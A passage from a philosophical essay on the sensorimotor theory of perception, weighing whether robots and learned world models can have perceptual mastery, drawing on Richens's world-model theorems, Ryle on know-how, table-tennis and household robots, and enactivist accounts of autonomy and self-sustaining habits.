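The bare tracker shows that success at one task doesn't prove that an agent has a model. But an agent might need a model to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks. An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, suggested that much less was needed. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a "model" by this standard, and they set out to prove a stronger result.

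Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, where it always sees exactly which state it is in. The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, written Pₛₛ′(a), never changes. From any state, some series of actions can reach any other. The agent has at least two actions, never chooses at random, and accepts goals from outside. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the choices such an agent makes can calculate an estimate of each Pₛₛ′(a) that is off by no more than:

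√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability. If P is 0.7 and n is 101, a perfect agent (δ = 0) determines P to within about 0.06. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) still determines P to within about 0.09.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on seven pushes out of ten and swings shut again each time. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must bet either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 0.62, so the agent switches to that. An observer who sees the choice switch between 6 and 7 can infer that the door opens on between 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. This range is narrower for bets on longer runs of pushes and wider if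 the agent is imperfect. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer recovers the agent's world model.

The argument does not apply to agents that look only one action ahead. Suppose an agent pursues only goals that it must reach with its next action, and it can push the door with either hand. If the left hand works seven times in ten and the right hand six, it uses the left. It would also use the left if that hand worked nine times in ten and the right hand only once. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no bounds on the probabilities. The bare tracker looks no further than its next turn and has only one goal, so the theorem rightly does not cover it.

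Richens and colleagues also tested their method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error of the recovered model was low and shrank roughly as 1/√n. This world is far simpler than a kitchen, but the experiment suggests that the result can still roughly hold when agents are competent at only some goals.

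The theorem is interesting for the sensorimotor theory because it grants the agent perfect access to the present. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and O'Regan and Noë's idea of the world as an external representation is similar. An agent can find a door by looking, but it can't see how often the door will open over the next ten pushes, and it has to bet on that before the first one. So an agent can consult the world instead of a map of the scene, but it still needs to know what its actions lead to.

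An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns changes in the environment rather than the new goals of the 2025 theorem. It applies to an agent that must keep making good decisions after someone intervenes in its surroundings. The agent knows what the intervention was but cannot practise. If its decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can use them to recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's success, except in a few unusually balanced cases.

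The proof again relies on finding the point where a choice flips. Suppose a doctor should treat patients exactly when a disease is more likely than not. In Richens and Everitt's method, she would face cases where, with probability q, someone has made sure that the patient has the disease, and otherwise the patient has it at the natural rate p. The total probability of disease is then q + (1 − q)p. If a perfect doctor starts treating when q reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so the natural rate must be 0.2.

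This theorem fits perception less well than the later one, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment on which its success depends, whereas sensorimotor contingencies concern what the agent's own movements change. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to hold without this assumption. But the theorem also fits human mastery poorly. Inverting glasses are the kind of intervention it covers, and the wearer knows what has changed. An agent that met the theorem's condition would adapt at once, but people need days of practice, so human mastery is not knowledge that adjusts to every change the person knows about.

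Real perceivers also don't see the full state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and that get only partial observations. The result holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still concern the real states. The agent needs its knowledge only to place the bet. After that, it can act at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and it may win without ever noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world.

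That last point does little harm to the sensorimotor theory, which is about input. Nayebi also has a result about input. In each test, the agent bets on whether a series of actions would lead to one of a set of possible observations. An agent that does well on average must keep track of any differences in its past that clearly change the right answers. This is very close to counterfactual knowledge of contingencies, and perhaps too close, since the tests are about what the agent would sense and it is no great surprise that agents that do well have that information. Nayebi concedes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A person who holds a bottle without wanting anything from it is not taking Nayebi's tests, so the theorems leave open how much she must know.

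### Whether the knowledge has to be a representation

Hutto would ask whether any of this amounts to representation. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. One might compare the observer who recovers the model to Loughlin's forester, who works out a tree's age from rings that have no content.

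The comparison is only partly fair. The agent at the door switches its bet between 6 and 7 because the door opens seven times in ten, and an agent trained on a looser door would switch somewhere else. If that second agent then met the stiffer door, it would lose bets over ten pushes and over a hundred, and it would choose badly in any longer plan that involved getting through. A single false value, say 0.9 where the truth is 0.7, would explain all these failures. That is a good reason to say that the agent is wrong about the door, and only a state with content can be wrong in that way. A radical enactivist could answer that the policy is a vast collection of separate adjustments, one for each goal, which training happened to make consistent. The theorems can't refute this, because they concern what an agent chooses and not how it arrives at its choices. The modelling tracker is a clearer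 case, because it uses stored values for the ball and the wall to compute what a step would reveal, and an engineer can change one of those values and watch the answer change.

### Learned world models in robots

Engineers now build systems that resemble the modelling tracker but learn their models. The term "world model" is now used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from predictors of an action's effects to video generators. Only a model that takes the agent's action as an input can supply action-conditioned predictions. A video generator that plausibly continues a clip without this input is only forecasting.

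*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system whose training divides along the same line. The developers first trained a network on ordinary video, so that it picked up background knowledge of the world largely by watching. They then froze that network and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on top of it, using a small amount of data from robots in action. The predictor takes the previous states and an action, and computes what the next video frame will be like. (It predicts the network's internal description of the frame, not the pixels.)

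To move a robot arm, the system uses its predictor to compute where different series of actions would lead. It picks the series whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the beginning of it, and then plans again from what the camera now shows. The developers call this planning "zero-shot" because the system needs no further training for the task. While planning, the system computes the sensory results of many movements that it never makes. For arm movements, it therefore has an explicit version of the readiness that MacKay's blind person must have for the neck and the label. If mastery is counterfactual knowledge, some machines have it to some degree.

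The robot's successes do not establish how much mastery it has. When the arm picks up a cup, its success confirms the prediction for the movement it made. It gives no evidence about the hundreds of movements the planner rejected, and mastery in the present sense is largely knowledge of what those would have done. A planner that searches for the best predicted result also tends to select predictions that look good because they are mistaken. Errors also accumulate when the predictor predicts several steps ahead, because each step builds on earlier predictions. The direct test would be to make the arm carry out rejected movements and compare the results with the predictions.

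As the painted bricks show, a predictor trained on recordings learns what followed when somebody chose to act, for reasons that may not appear on camera. This risk may grow as engineers merge prediction with control. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes models that predict future observations and actions jointly, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) is one attempt to build such a "world-action model" on representations like those of V-JEPA 2. A joint model captures which actions and observations go together, but this gives P(o | h, do(a)) only if nothing outside the record influenced both the choice of action and its result. A robot that tries out movements itself, and sometimes picks them at random, avoids the problem because its choices then don't depend on anything it has failed to record.

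If someone unplugs the arm and the camera but leaves the predictor running on a server, it can still compute the next frame from a stored frame and an action as well as before, so its counterfactual knowledge is intact. Yet O'Regan and Noë did not credit a laptop with mastery, because it had no body, and presumably they would not credit the server either. Either mastery requires more than knowledge of what would happen, or it requires a practical kind of knowledge that a predictor without an arm cannot have.

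## Mastery as bodily skill

O'Regan and Noë say that visual experience rests on know-how, and a person shows know-how by doing things well, such as turning a bottle to find its label or keeping her eyes on a bird while she walks. If mastery is a bodily skill, then whether a machine has it is partly a question of what the machine can physically do. A server with no arm attached can predict what an arm would meet, but its inability to pick anything up counts against its having mastery.

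### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used the distinction in his title to attack the "intellectualist" view that doing something intelligently means considering a truth about how to do it and then acting on it. He imagined a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorizes them and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he could misapply that one too. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, nobody could ever begin.

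An intellectualist might reply that the good player knows the maxims implicitly. Ryle calls this a "shuffle", because someone could know the maxims implicitly and still play like a fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that following a rule is itself something people can get wrong and master by practice, so an appeal to rules leaves that skill unexplained.

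Ryle also considers the proposal that a cook's skill consists in knowing many truths of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such", which is very close to counterfactual knowledge. He answers that someone could accept any number of these truths, and even teach them well, without being able to cook or drive, and that a clever cook may never have considered one.

This is a good argument that predictions alone don't amount to skill, but it doesn't rule out building a skill from predictions. The modelling tracker calculates the results of several turns, and a few lines of code then pick the best turn without using a further prediction about how to pick. Ryle's regress starts only if the step from knowledge to action has to be another intelligent act, and in a machine that step can be mechanical.

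### What perceivers are skilled at

O'Regan and Noë call mastery practical because perceivers can't state the laws they rely on. Nobody could list all the ways a convex surface distorts as the eye moves over it. They think this also explains why experience is hard to put into words. The laws connect commands along thousands of motor nerves with input along thousands of sensory fibres. People use these laws the same way they tie their shoelaces, without being able to describe everything the skill involves.

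If perceiving takes skill, someone could have working eyes and still not see. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, calls this "experiential blindness" and argues that it occurs. One of his cases is S.B., who had been blind since infancy until surgeons gave him new corneas. When the bandages came off, S.B. heard a voice, turned towards it and saw a blur, which he took for a face only because he knew that voices come from faces. A month later he still didn't look round a room when he sat down in it. Noë's explanation is that S.B. had visual sensations but no practical understanding of how they would change as he moved. He admits that S.B.'s eyes and visual cortex may instead have given him abnormal sensations after long disuse.

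Distorting goggles make a cleaner test, because the light reaching the eye stays sharp and carries as much information as before. In Ivo Kohler's mid-twentieth-century experiments, a subject known as K saw walls slant, roads arch and a truck bend as he followed it with his eyes. Noë concludes that K's trouble lay in his understanding of the stimulation, not in the stimulation itself. But K could still tell that he was looking at a truck, and Noë accepts that the blindness was only partial. The case supports a link between skill and seeing the position and shape of things, but it gives much less support to the idea that without skill there would be no visual experience at all.

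There is also some doubt about what the perceiver is skilled at. Hutto found it absurd that ordinary people should know how to shift images across their retinas, and it is absurd if this means something people set out to do. Someone who wants to read a label turns the bottle until the label faces her. Images slide across her retinas as she does so, but her plan involves only the bottle, her hand and the label. If one describes a skill by what the agent is trying to do, then perceptual skill is skill at getting more of a thing into view or within reach, and the retinal geometry is part of the underlying mechanism. A robot could then have the same skill with a quite different mechanism.

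### Marks of skill

Not every bodily competence is a skill. Hutto points out that he never learned how to breathe, so his breathing isn't practical knowledge, whereas a diver has to learn to control her breath. Ryle also distinguishes drill from training. A circus seal drilled in complicated tricks and a recruit drilled to slope arms will both perform perfectly without using any intelligence. A recruit trained to shoot and read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them, so he can judge his own performance.

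Ryle's recruit suggests looking at whether a machine corrects both its errors and the method that led to them, whether it copes with conditions in which it hasn't practised, whether it can relearn when its body changes, and whether it can put one ability to several uses.

The tracker with one setting corrects its errors but not its method. It turns k degrees for each pixel of error, and if a mechanic fits a lens that moves the image 50 pixels per degree instead of 10, it loses the plane. A small addition to the program repairs this. After each turn, the tracker divides the distance the image moved by the angle it turned. That gives it g, the number of pixels per degree, and it resets k to 0.5/g. Suppose that the plane hangs still and that the error is 80 pixels when the new lens goes on:

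- The tracker turns 0.05 × 80 = 4 degrees. The image moves 200 pixels, so the error becomes 80 − 200 = −120.
- It calculates g = 200/4 = 50 and sets k to 0.5/50 = 0.01.
- It turns back by 1.2 degrees, which moves the image 60 pixels the other way and leaves an error of −60. The next errors are −30 and −15.

The same addition also works for a mirror that reverses the image, so that g is −10. The first turn increases the error from 80 to 120, and the second reduces it to 60.

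People who put on reversing goggles need far longer, and Noë describes their progress in stages. At first vision is partly disrupted. Then things on the left look as if they are on the right, although the wearer still feels her hand where it really is. Later, vision overrides touch and hearing, so that an object on the left even sounds as if it is on the right. If the wearer actively explores her surroundings, things finally look to be where they really are. Taking the goggles off then disrupts her vision just as putting them on did. The improved tracker shows this last effect too, since its first turn after someone removes the mirror is in the wrong direction.

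So relearning is easy if there is only one number to relearn. But the tracker can use its value of g only to follow planes. Ryle describes a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed, even when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. In Ryle's view the man no longer knows the distance. He has it as a museum has an exhibit, when he ought to have it as a workshop has a tool. The tracker's g is at least a tool, but it has only one use. The flexibility Ryle wants is the hardest of these marks to fake with an extra line of code.

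### The ping-pong robot

In their commentary on O'Regan and Noë's article, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio imagine a robot that plays good ping-pong using visual input. It learns about its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses what it learns to pursue simple goals, such as winning, but not by too many points. They say that this robot meets every condition in the theory, but that it is implausible that it has even a modest visual experience. They think one could accept everything O'Regan and Noë say as an account of how visual experiences get their contents and still wonder why there is any experience.

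O'Regan and Noë agree that the robot probably isn't conscious, and say that their approach would lead one to expect this. They consider the robot "far too simple" because it lacks the background capacities (they list intentions, thoughts, concepts and language) without which it makes little sense to attribute experiences to anything. Its mastery is also very simple compared with the enormously complicated effects that movement has on an animal's senses. But they still maintain that once a robot uses its mastery to deal with the world in a thoughtful and adaptable way, one has to accept that it has at least primitive visual experiences.

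This reply is hard to reconcile with the article itself. There, O'Regan and Noë said that to have visual awareness, a creature "or a machine for that matter" must exercise mastery of the relevant contingencies and use that exercise for thought and planning. A robot that holds back so as not to win by too much is doing a little planning. They also said that visual awareness is a matter of degree, so a very simple robot should have very little of it rather than none. To deny the robot any visual awareness, they need a threshold, and they don't say where it is or why there should be one.

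The demand for concepts is also hard to pin down. Noë has since argued that perceiving does require concepts, but he describes this as loosening the criteria for having a concept rather than demanding more of perceivers, and he counts sensorimotor skills as concepts. If a sensorimotor skill is a kind of concept, a robot that is granted the skill can't be disqualified for having no concepts. In their reply to the charge of behaviourism, O'Regan and Noë describe concept formation in terms an engineer could work with. The brain, they say, sorts contingencies into categories such as red, blue and green, and then uses the fact that one of them applies, much as "an expert system or AI device" might.

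### Robots that play, and robots that tidy up

Clark and Toribio pointed out that ping-pong robots exist, and cited Russell Andersson's from 1988. Andersson, who worked at Bell Laboratories, equipped an industrial arm with a bat and cameras, and his system revised its planned stroke as the ball approached. It makes sense to call that machine too simple, but the description may not fit its successors as well.

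D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a much better player in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024). The robot played 29 matches against people it had never faced and won 13. It beat all the beginners, won 55 per cent of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against the most advanced. It has a set of separately trained strokes and a record of what each stroke tends to achieve against different kinds of ball. A higher-level controller uses these records to choose a stroke, and adjusts its preferences during a match according to what works against that opponent.

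This is close to O'Regan and Noë's requirement that a robot use information about its own exercise of mastery in planning and acting. It is also a narrow case of judging one's own performance. The robot couldn't serve, and it was weak against backspin. It could change which stroke it picked, but it did not learn a new one during a match, whereas a club player who keeps putting backspin balls into the net will eventually change her stroke.

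The robot also watches the ball through fixed cameras, so its view of the table doesn't change when it moves. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that kept up a rally of 106 consecutive shots with a person, and that robot also depended on cameras fixed around the room. Stepping forward doesn't make the ball loom in these robots' view, and turning right doesn't make it slide to the left. Their actions do affect what the cameras pick up, since the ball flies off the bat, but nearly all the contingencies that O'Regan and Noë regard as distinctively visual are missing. The robots can therefore be good at table tennis without being skilled at looking. This seems a better answer to Clark and Toribio than the one they received, because it rests on the theory's own conditions and needs no threshold of complexity. However, it would no longer work if an engineer moved the cameras to the robot's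 head.

Household robots usually carry cameras on their bodies or arms. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a controller for wheeled, two-armed robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where they had never been. The robots made mistakes, but cupboards and clutter differ from home to home, so the work required a kind of transfer to new conditions that table tennis never requires of a robot. The controller was also built from a network trained on text and pictures, and it takes instructions in words, so the complaint that robots have no language is less straightforward than it was in 2001.

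It is unclear how deep such skills go. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several controllers of this general type, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements, on tasks with a simulated arm. Controllers that had succeeded about 95 per cent of the time fell below 30 per cent after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm. Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference because the controllers tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

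A person who leans to one side can still pick up a cup. According to the theory, a perceiver should handle this change easily because she has mastered how the view varies with the position of the eye. A controller that fails when the camera shifts has probably learned which movements go with which pictures, which is closer to what Ryle calls drill than to what he calls training. However, the controllers had no chance to practise from the new angle, so their low scores are evidence about transfer, not relearning. People wearing goggles that bend or reverse the light also do badly at first, but shifting a camera is a less drastic change.

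On this evidence, "too simple" is still a reasonable description of the robots, though the reasons have changed. They can correct errors, use records of their own performance and work in unfamiliar rooms, but no single robot does all of this, and small changes can still make them fail. These are shortcomings of skill that engineers can measure and reduce. If O'Regan and Noë's reply depends on them, it gets weaker as robots improve. The reply avoids this problem if it depends on thoughts and intentions instead, but then bodily skill isn't what separates the robot from a perceiver.

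### Block's laptop

Ned Block's laptop case involves almost no skill. The laptop contains the visual contingencies of a patient who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and can do little more than blink. Block thinks O'Regan and Noë's view commits them to saying that the laptop would have the same visual experience as the patient.

Block suggests cutting a ping-pong ball in half and putting one half over each eye to get an idea of that experience. He finds the result poor in information but no less vivid than ordinary sight. The patient surely has some such experience, and the laptop surely has none. Block thinks the trouble is a kind of behaviourism, and he compares two computers that do the same sums. One works in decimal, while the other translates into binary and back, with delays added so that the timing matches. Nobody could tell them apart from outside, but they work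 differently inside. Similarly, he says, either an experience or a simple calculation without any experience could link the same inputs and outputs.

O'Regan and Noë reply that a laptop, having no body, lacks the relevant know-how. They add that the patient has other senses, so she would feel the heat of a glowing object if it came nearer, and that the laptop has no capacity for thought or perceptual attention. They think the laptop would probably be conscious if it had understanding and a body that worked somewhat like ours.

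The point about know-how is sound but limited. The laptop is like Ryle's chess pupil, who has the maxims but can't play. But suppose an engineer gives it a light sensor and a shutter that it can open and close. It can now "blink", compare the result with its table, and correct the table if the shutter sticks. It has a body of sorts, and about as much skill as the patient has left. The point about heat doesn't rule out mastery either, since the engineer could easily add a thermometer. The remaining objection is that the laptop lacks thought and attention, which was also the main point of the reply to Clark and Toribio.

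The patient raises a further difficulty, because most of her visual skill lies in things she can no longer do, such as walking round a table or turning a jug. Presumably she still knows how to do them. Ryle treats know-how as a lasting skill that a person has even when she isn't using it, and it is natural to say that a pianist with both arms in plaster still knows how to play. But if know-how can outlast the ability to act, then a computer that has been disconnected from the arm it used to control may have it too, and requiring a body clearly rules out only machines that have never had one.

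### How like ours must the body be?

If skill depends on the body, then a robot with a different body has different skills, and perhaps different experiences or none. Clark and Toribio call this worry "sensorimotor chauvinism". They imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Some of its sensorimotor contingencies differ from ours, so the theory seems to imply that its experience differs too. They see no reason to believe that every such difference would affect experience, and they challenge O'Regan and Noë to reject the implication or show that every difference in contingencies changes what one sees.

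The answer depends on the level of description. Described coarsely, the laws of vision can hold even for a person who perceives through a camera and vibrators on her skin, so O'Regan and Noë are willing to call this a kind of seeing. Creatures built very differently from us could, to an important degree, have experiences like ours. But they also say that physical differences must bring differences in the quality of experience, and that two systems can have the same knowledge of contingencies "all the way down" only if their bodies are also identical all the way down in the relevant respects. They present this as a departure from classical functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. They still agree with functionalists that no special property of nerve tissue matters for consciousness, and that the body matters because it fixes the patterns of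 input and output.

In effect they accept the second half of the challenge without showing what it requires. Their position is also hard to believe. A child's eyes grow, a tired person's eyes move more slowly, and someone who swaps her glasses for contact lenses changes how the image moves when she turns her head. If every one of these changes altered the quality of experience, people's experience would constantly change without their noticing. O'Regan can't easily claim that this happens, because by his own condition of cognitive access, a difference that a person can't use in thought, decision or speech is not a felt difference.

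Clark and Toribio had already made a similar suggestion. They suspect that conscious vision is tied more closely to memory, reasoning and planning than to the fine control of movement. The need to use contingencies in planning would then filter out differences that don't matter at that level. A robot's body would have to match ours only in whatever affects the distinctions the robot can draw and use, and could differ in how fast its eyes move or how they are wired.

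How much mastery depends on the details of the body varies from one quality to another. In O'Regan and Noë's example of a straight line, it depends on them very little. If an eye moves along a line that is long enough, the pattern of light on the retina doesn't change, because every receptor that was on the line is still on it. This would hold even if the retina were corrugated and the optic nerve scrambled, and it would hold for a camera. A robot could therefore master this mark of straightness with nearly any eye that it can move. Colour depends much more on the eye, because O'Regan and Noë's account of it relies on the unevenness of the retina. An ordinary camera has the same mixture of colour sensors across its whole chip, so it would pass over a red patch and a blue one without producing the changes they describe. If O'Regan and Noë are right about colour, a robot with such a camera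 might share our mastery of straight lines but have nothing like our mastery of red, however well it sorted red blocks from blue ones.

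## Whether mastery needs goals of the agent's own

A machine can correct its errors only if something counts as an error. The table-tennis robot's designers decided that hitting the ball into the net is an error, just as the missile's builders decided that it should stay on the plane's tail. Autopoietic enactivists regard this as a deeper problem than any lack of flexibility. They hold that a system has mastery only if doing well or badly matters to the system itself, and a robot could return every ball without meeting that condition.

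### Borrowed standards of success

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, press this objection against robots that already have bodies, sensors and motors. They write mainly about meaning and agency, but they also turn the argument on O'Regan and Noë. Exercising a skill, they say, takes an intention and an agent who has it, and a loop between sensors and motors supplies neither. Applied to mastery, the objection runs as follows:

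1. To master something is to be able to do it well, so there must be a standard by which one can do it well or badly.
2. A standard of success exists only where success matters to someone.
3. Nothing matters to a designed machine. It borrows its standard from the people who built or trained it.
4. A designed machine therefore has mastery only by courtesy, as a way of talking about what its makers wanted.

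O'Regan and Noë accept the first step, since they tie mastery to a purpose. In support of the third, Froese and Ziemke discuss the computer scientist Stan Franklin's claim that every autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, has one overriding concern, namely what to do next. They think this can only be a metaphor for the thermostat, because its designer gave it its agenda. The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a similar point about a target-seeking torpedo. He argued that sensing and moving are not enough to make the torpedo a whole to which a purpose could belong, because there also has to be a centre of concern between the two.

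Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if it uses what it senses to trigger actions that keep it within some limit. Their example was a robot that must keep moving without falling off a table. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then cease to be cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. An observer can evidently add or remove such a standard without changing the robot. That is a good reason to say that the standard isn't the robot's own, but it doesn't support the second step of the objection.

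### What would make a goal the agent's own

Jonas thought that organisms differ from feedback machines in how they exist. A torpedo in storage is still a torpedo, but an organism has to keep going, because "to be going is its very existence". Autopoietic enactivists have turned this idea into a set of definitions, which Froese and Ziemke bring together.

The definition of autonomy comes from the biologist Francisco Varela. A system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to arise and continue, and together form a unit distinct from its surroundings. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane and renew one another, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting away. This kind of organisation in molecules is called autopoiesis. Varela also applied the wider notion of autonomy to nervous and immune systems. It has little to do with the engineering sense,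 in which a robot is autonomous if it runs without an operator.

A system is precarious if its conditions tend to break it up, so that it lasts only as long as its own activity holds it together. A cell is precarious, unlike a pebble. Jonas held that a precarious system's most basic concern is to continue existing.

Autonomy alone provides a very crude norm. Everything that doesn't destroy the system is equally good for it, and an event that does destroy it leaves nothing for the event to be bad for. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added another condition, adaptivity. The states in which a system can survive form its viability set. An adaptive system, at least when it is near the edge of this set, distinguishes changes that take it towards the edge from changes that take it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. Suppose a cell has 12 units of sugar, loses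 2 a minute, and dies when it has none left. A merely robust cell carries on as before and dies in six minutes unless it happens to drift into more sugar. An adaptive cell responds to the fall while it still has, say, 4 units, and keeps changing direction until its sugar begins to rise.

Sense-making, or evaluating a situation as good or bad for one's own continuation, requires both autonomy and adaptivity. A patch of sugar, for example, is only a chemical concentration unless there is a cell that needs it as food.

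On these definitions, norms come from how a system is organised now, whereas Hutto traced them to what an organ did for its owner's ancestors. On Froese and Ziemke's view, Davidson's swampman would have norms of his own as soon as he existed, but a robot would not acquire any through long training. Simulated evolution wouldn't provide them either, because a programmer decides which robots to copy.

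Froese and Ziemke claim that a meaningful perspective depends on precarious existence, but they admit in a footnote that this doesn't follow logically. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent the resulting theory is. They also present autonomy and adaptivity as necessary for agency, and expect other requirements to be added.

### Hunger signals, rewards and batteries

An engineer might respond by giving the robot needs. The cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke agree that such inputs affect what the robot does, but they think saying the robot drinks because it wants to relieve its thirst is at best a metaphor. An added "value system" only complicates the function that leads from sensors to motors. Relabelling the hunger input "input 7" would not change the robot's behaviour.

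As it stands, this argument is too broad because it also applies to a rat. A rat's hunger modifies the path from its senses to its muscles too, and relabelling the rat's neurons would change nothing either. The difference has to lie in what depends on the signal, since a rat that ignores its hunger for long enough dies, while a robot that ignores input 7 only fails to do what its owner wants.

The same test applies to a reward signal, the number that a training program supplies after an action and that the system learns to increase. If an engineer reverses the sign, so that the table-tennis robot scores whenever it hits the net, the robot will learn to hit the net and will not be harmed by doing so. A cell whose regulation was reversed, so that it swam away from sugar, would soon die. If the robot faced deletion whenever its score dropped, its existence would be at risk, but its activity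 would still do nothing to produce its own parts.

A homeostatic variable, which the system keeps within limits, comes closer to being a goal of the agent's own. A robot might head for its charging dock when its battery falls towards 20 per cent. If 20 per cent counts as the edge of its viability set, the robot satisfies Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. But an engineer chose the figure, and a flat battery leaves the robot intact. Froese and Ziemke accept such machines as a way to study adaptivity on its own. They also point out that homeostasis protects only the variables it regulates. The robot may keep its charge above 20 per cent while the circuit that reads the battery corrodes, whereas a cell maintains its whole organisation, including the part that does the regulating.

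### Mastery as a cycle of breakdown and repair

The enactivists' case so far concerns agency in general. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran connect it with mastery in their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life*. They pick out sensorimotor coordinations within an agent's sensorimotor habitat (the paths it actually follows). These coordinations are groups of regularities that the agent relies on to get something done. A sensorimotor scheme organises several coordinations under some norm.

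Their account of mastery adapts an idea from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. He used the word "equilibration" for the process by which a child whose ways of acting no longer fit the world changes them until they fit again. On this account, an agent has mastery in so far as it can reorganise its schemes when they break down. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, illustrate such schemes with a person bouncing a basketball. One cycle goes like this:

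- The player pushes the ball down, readies her hand while it bounces, and receives it. Each act sets up the next, and receiving the ball puts her in a position to push it again.
- Somebody hands her a misshapen ball, which bounces off to one side. Her hand goes to the usual place and meets nothing. She can't receive the ball, so the scheme breaks down.
- She changes something. She may keep the same three acts and perform them differently, perhaps by pushing more gently and following the ball with her hand. Or she may alter the scheme itself, by adding a step to the side or by giving up bouncing and kicking the ball instead.
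- If the ball comes back to her hand, she can push it again and the scheme is running. It now copes with a wider range of balls, so the next odd one will disturb it less.

Piaget distinguished three ways of dealing with such disturbances. An agent can ignore them, alter its behaviour to compensate for ones it has met before, or anticipate them and act so that they don't arise. The third seems to require counterfactual knowledge, since the player has to grasp what the ball would do if she pushed it as usual.

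Unlike a bare list of laws, this account can explain why agents master some sensorimotor contingencies and not others. A body's sensorimotor environment contains many regularities that nobody learns, such as how the view changes when one hops backwards with one eye shut. On this account, agents learn the ones they need to keep their activities going.

It is less clear that equilibration excludes machines. When a reversing mirror makes the improved tracker's error grow, the tracker resets itself and resumes the chase, which looks like a small cycle of breakdown and repair. An enactivist will say that the growing error is a breakdown only because engineers want the error to be zero, whereas the player's own activity has stopped. But if she only has to keep doing something, she could just as well kick the ball or go home. Saying that she has failed to master bouncing requires a standard for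 bouncing in particular. According to *Sensorimotor Life*, schemes support one another in a network, and anything that damages the network is bad for the agent. Giving up on the ball might therefore count as a failure for someone whose friendships revolve around basketball, but not for a retired professional who has lost interest in the game, even though she may still be highly skilled at bouncing a ball.

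### Habits that sustain themselves

No robot in this debate has a metabolism, and Froese and Ziemke leave it open whether a metabolism is the only way to exist precariously. Barandiaran argued in 2016, in *Autonomy and Enactivism*, that enactivists should look for autonomy in behaviour as well as in molecules. His main example was habit. A habit gets stronger with each performance and fades without it, so it helps produce the conditions for its own survival. What sustains a habit can also harm the body, as smoking does. If such patterns have norms of their own, a machine that forms habits might have norms without being alive.

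Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, tried this in simulation. Each robot has two wheels and moves around a square arena in which a source of light and sound travels in circles, stopping briefly on each lap. Some robots have two directional light sensors. Others have two sound sensors that register only how fast the source is approaching or receding. The robots have no task, and nothing scores what they do.

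The controller records samples of the robot's behaviour, called nodes. Each node stores a combination of sensor and motor values and how those values were changing at the time. When the robot comes near a recorded combination again, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before. In unfamiliar states, the motors vary at random. Each node has a weight that starts at 1,000 and falls by 5 per unit of simulated time, so a node the robot never revisits disappears after 200 units. While the robot's state exactly matches a node, the weight rises at a rate of 1,995 per unit, so spending a tenth of a unit in that state keeps the node for about 40 more units. Paths across a lawn work in a similar way. Walkers wear them into the grass, later walkers tend to follow them, and the grass grows back over unused ones.

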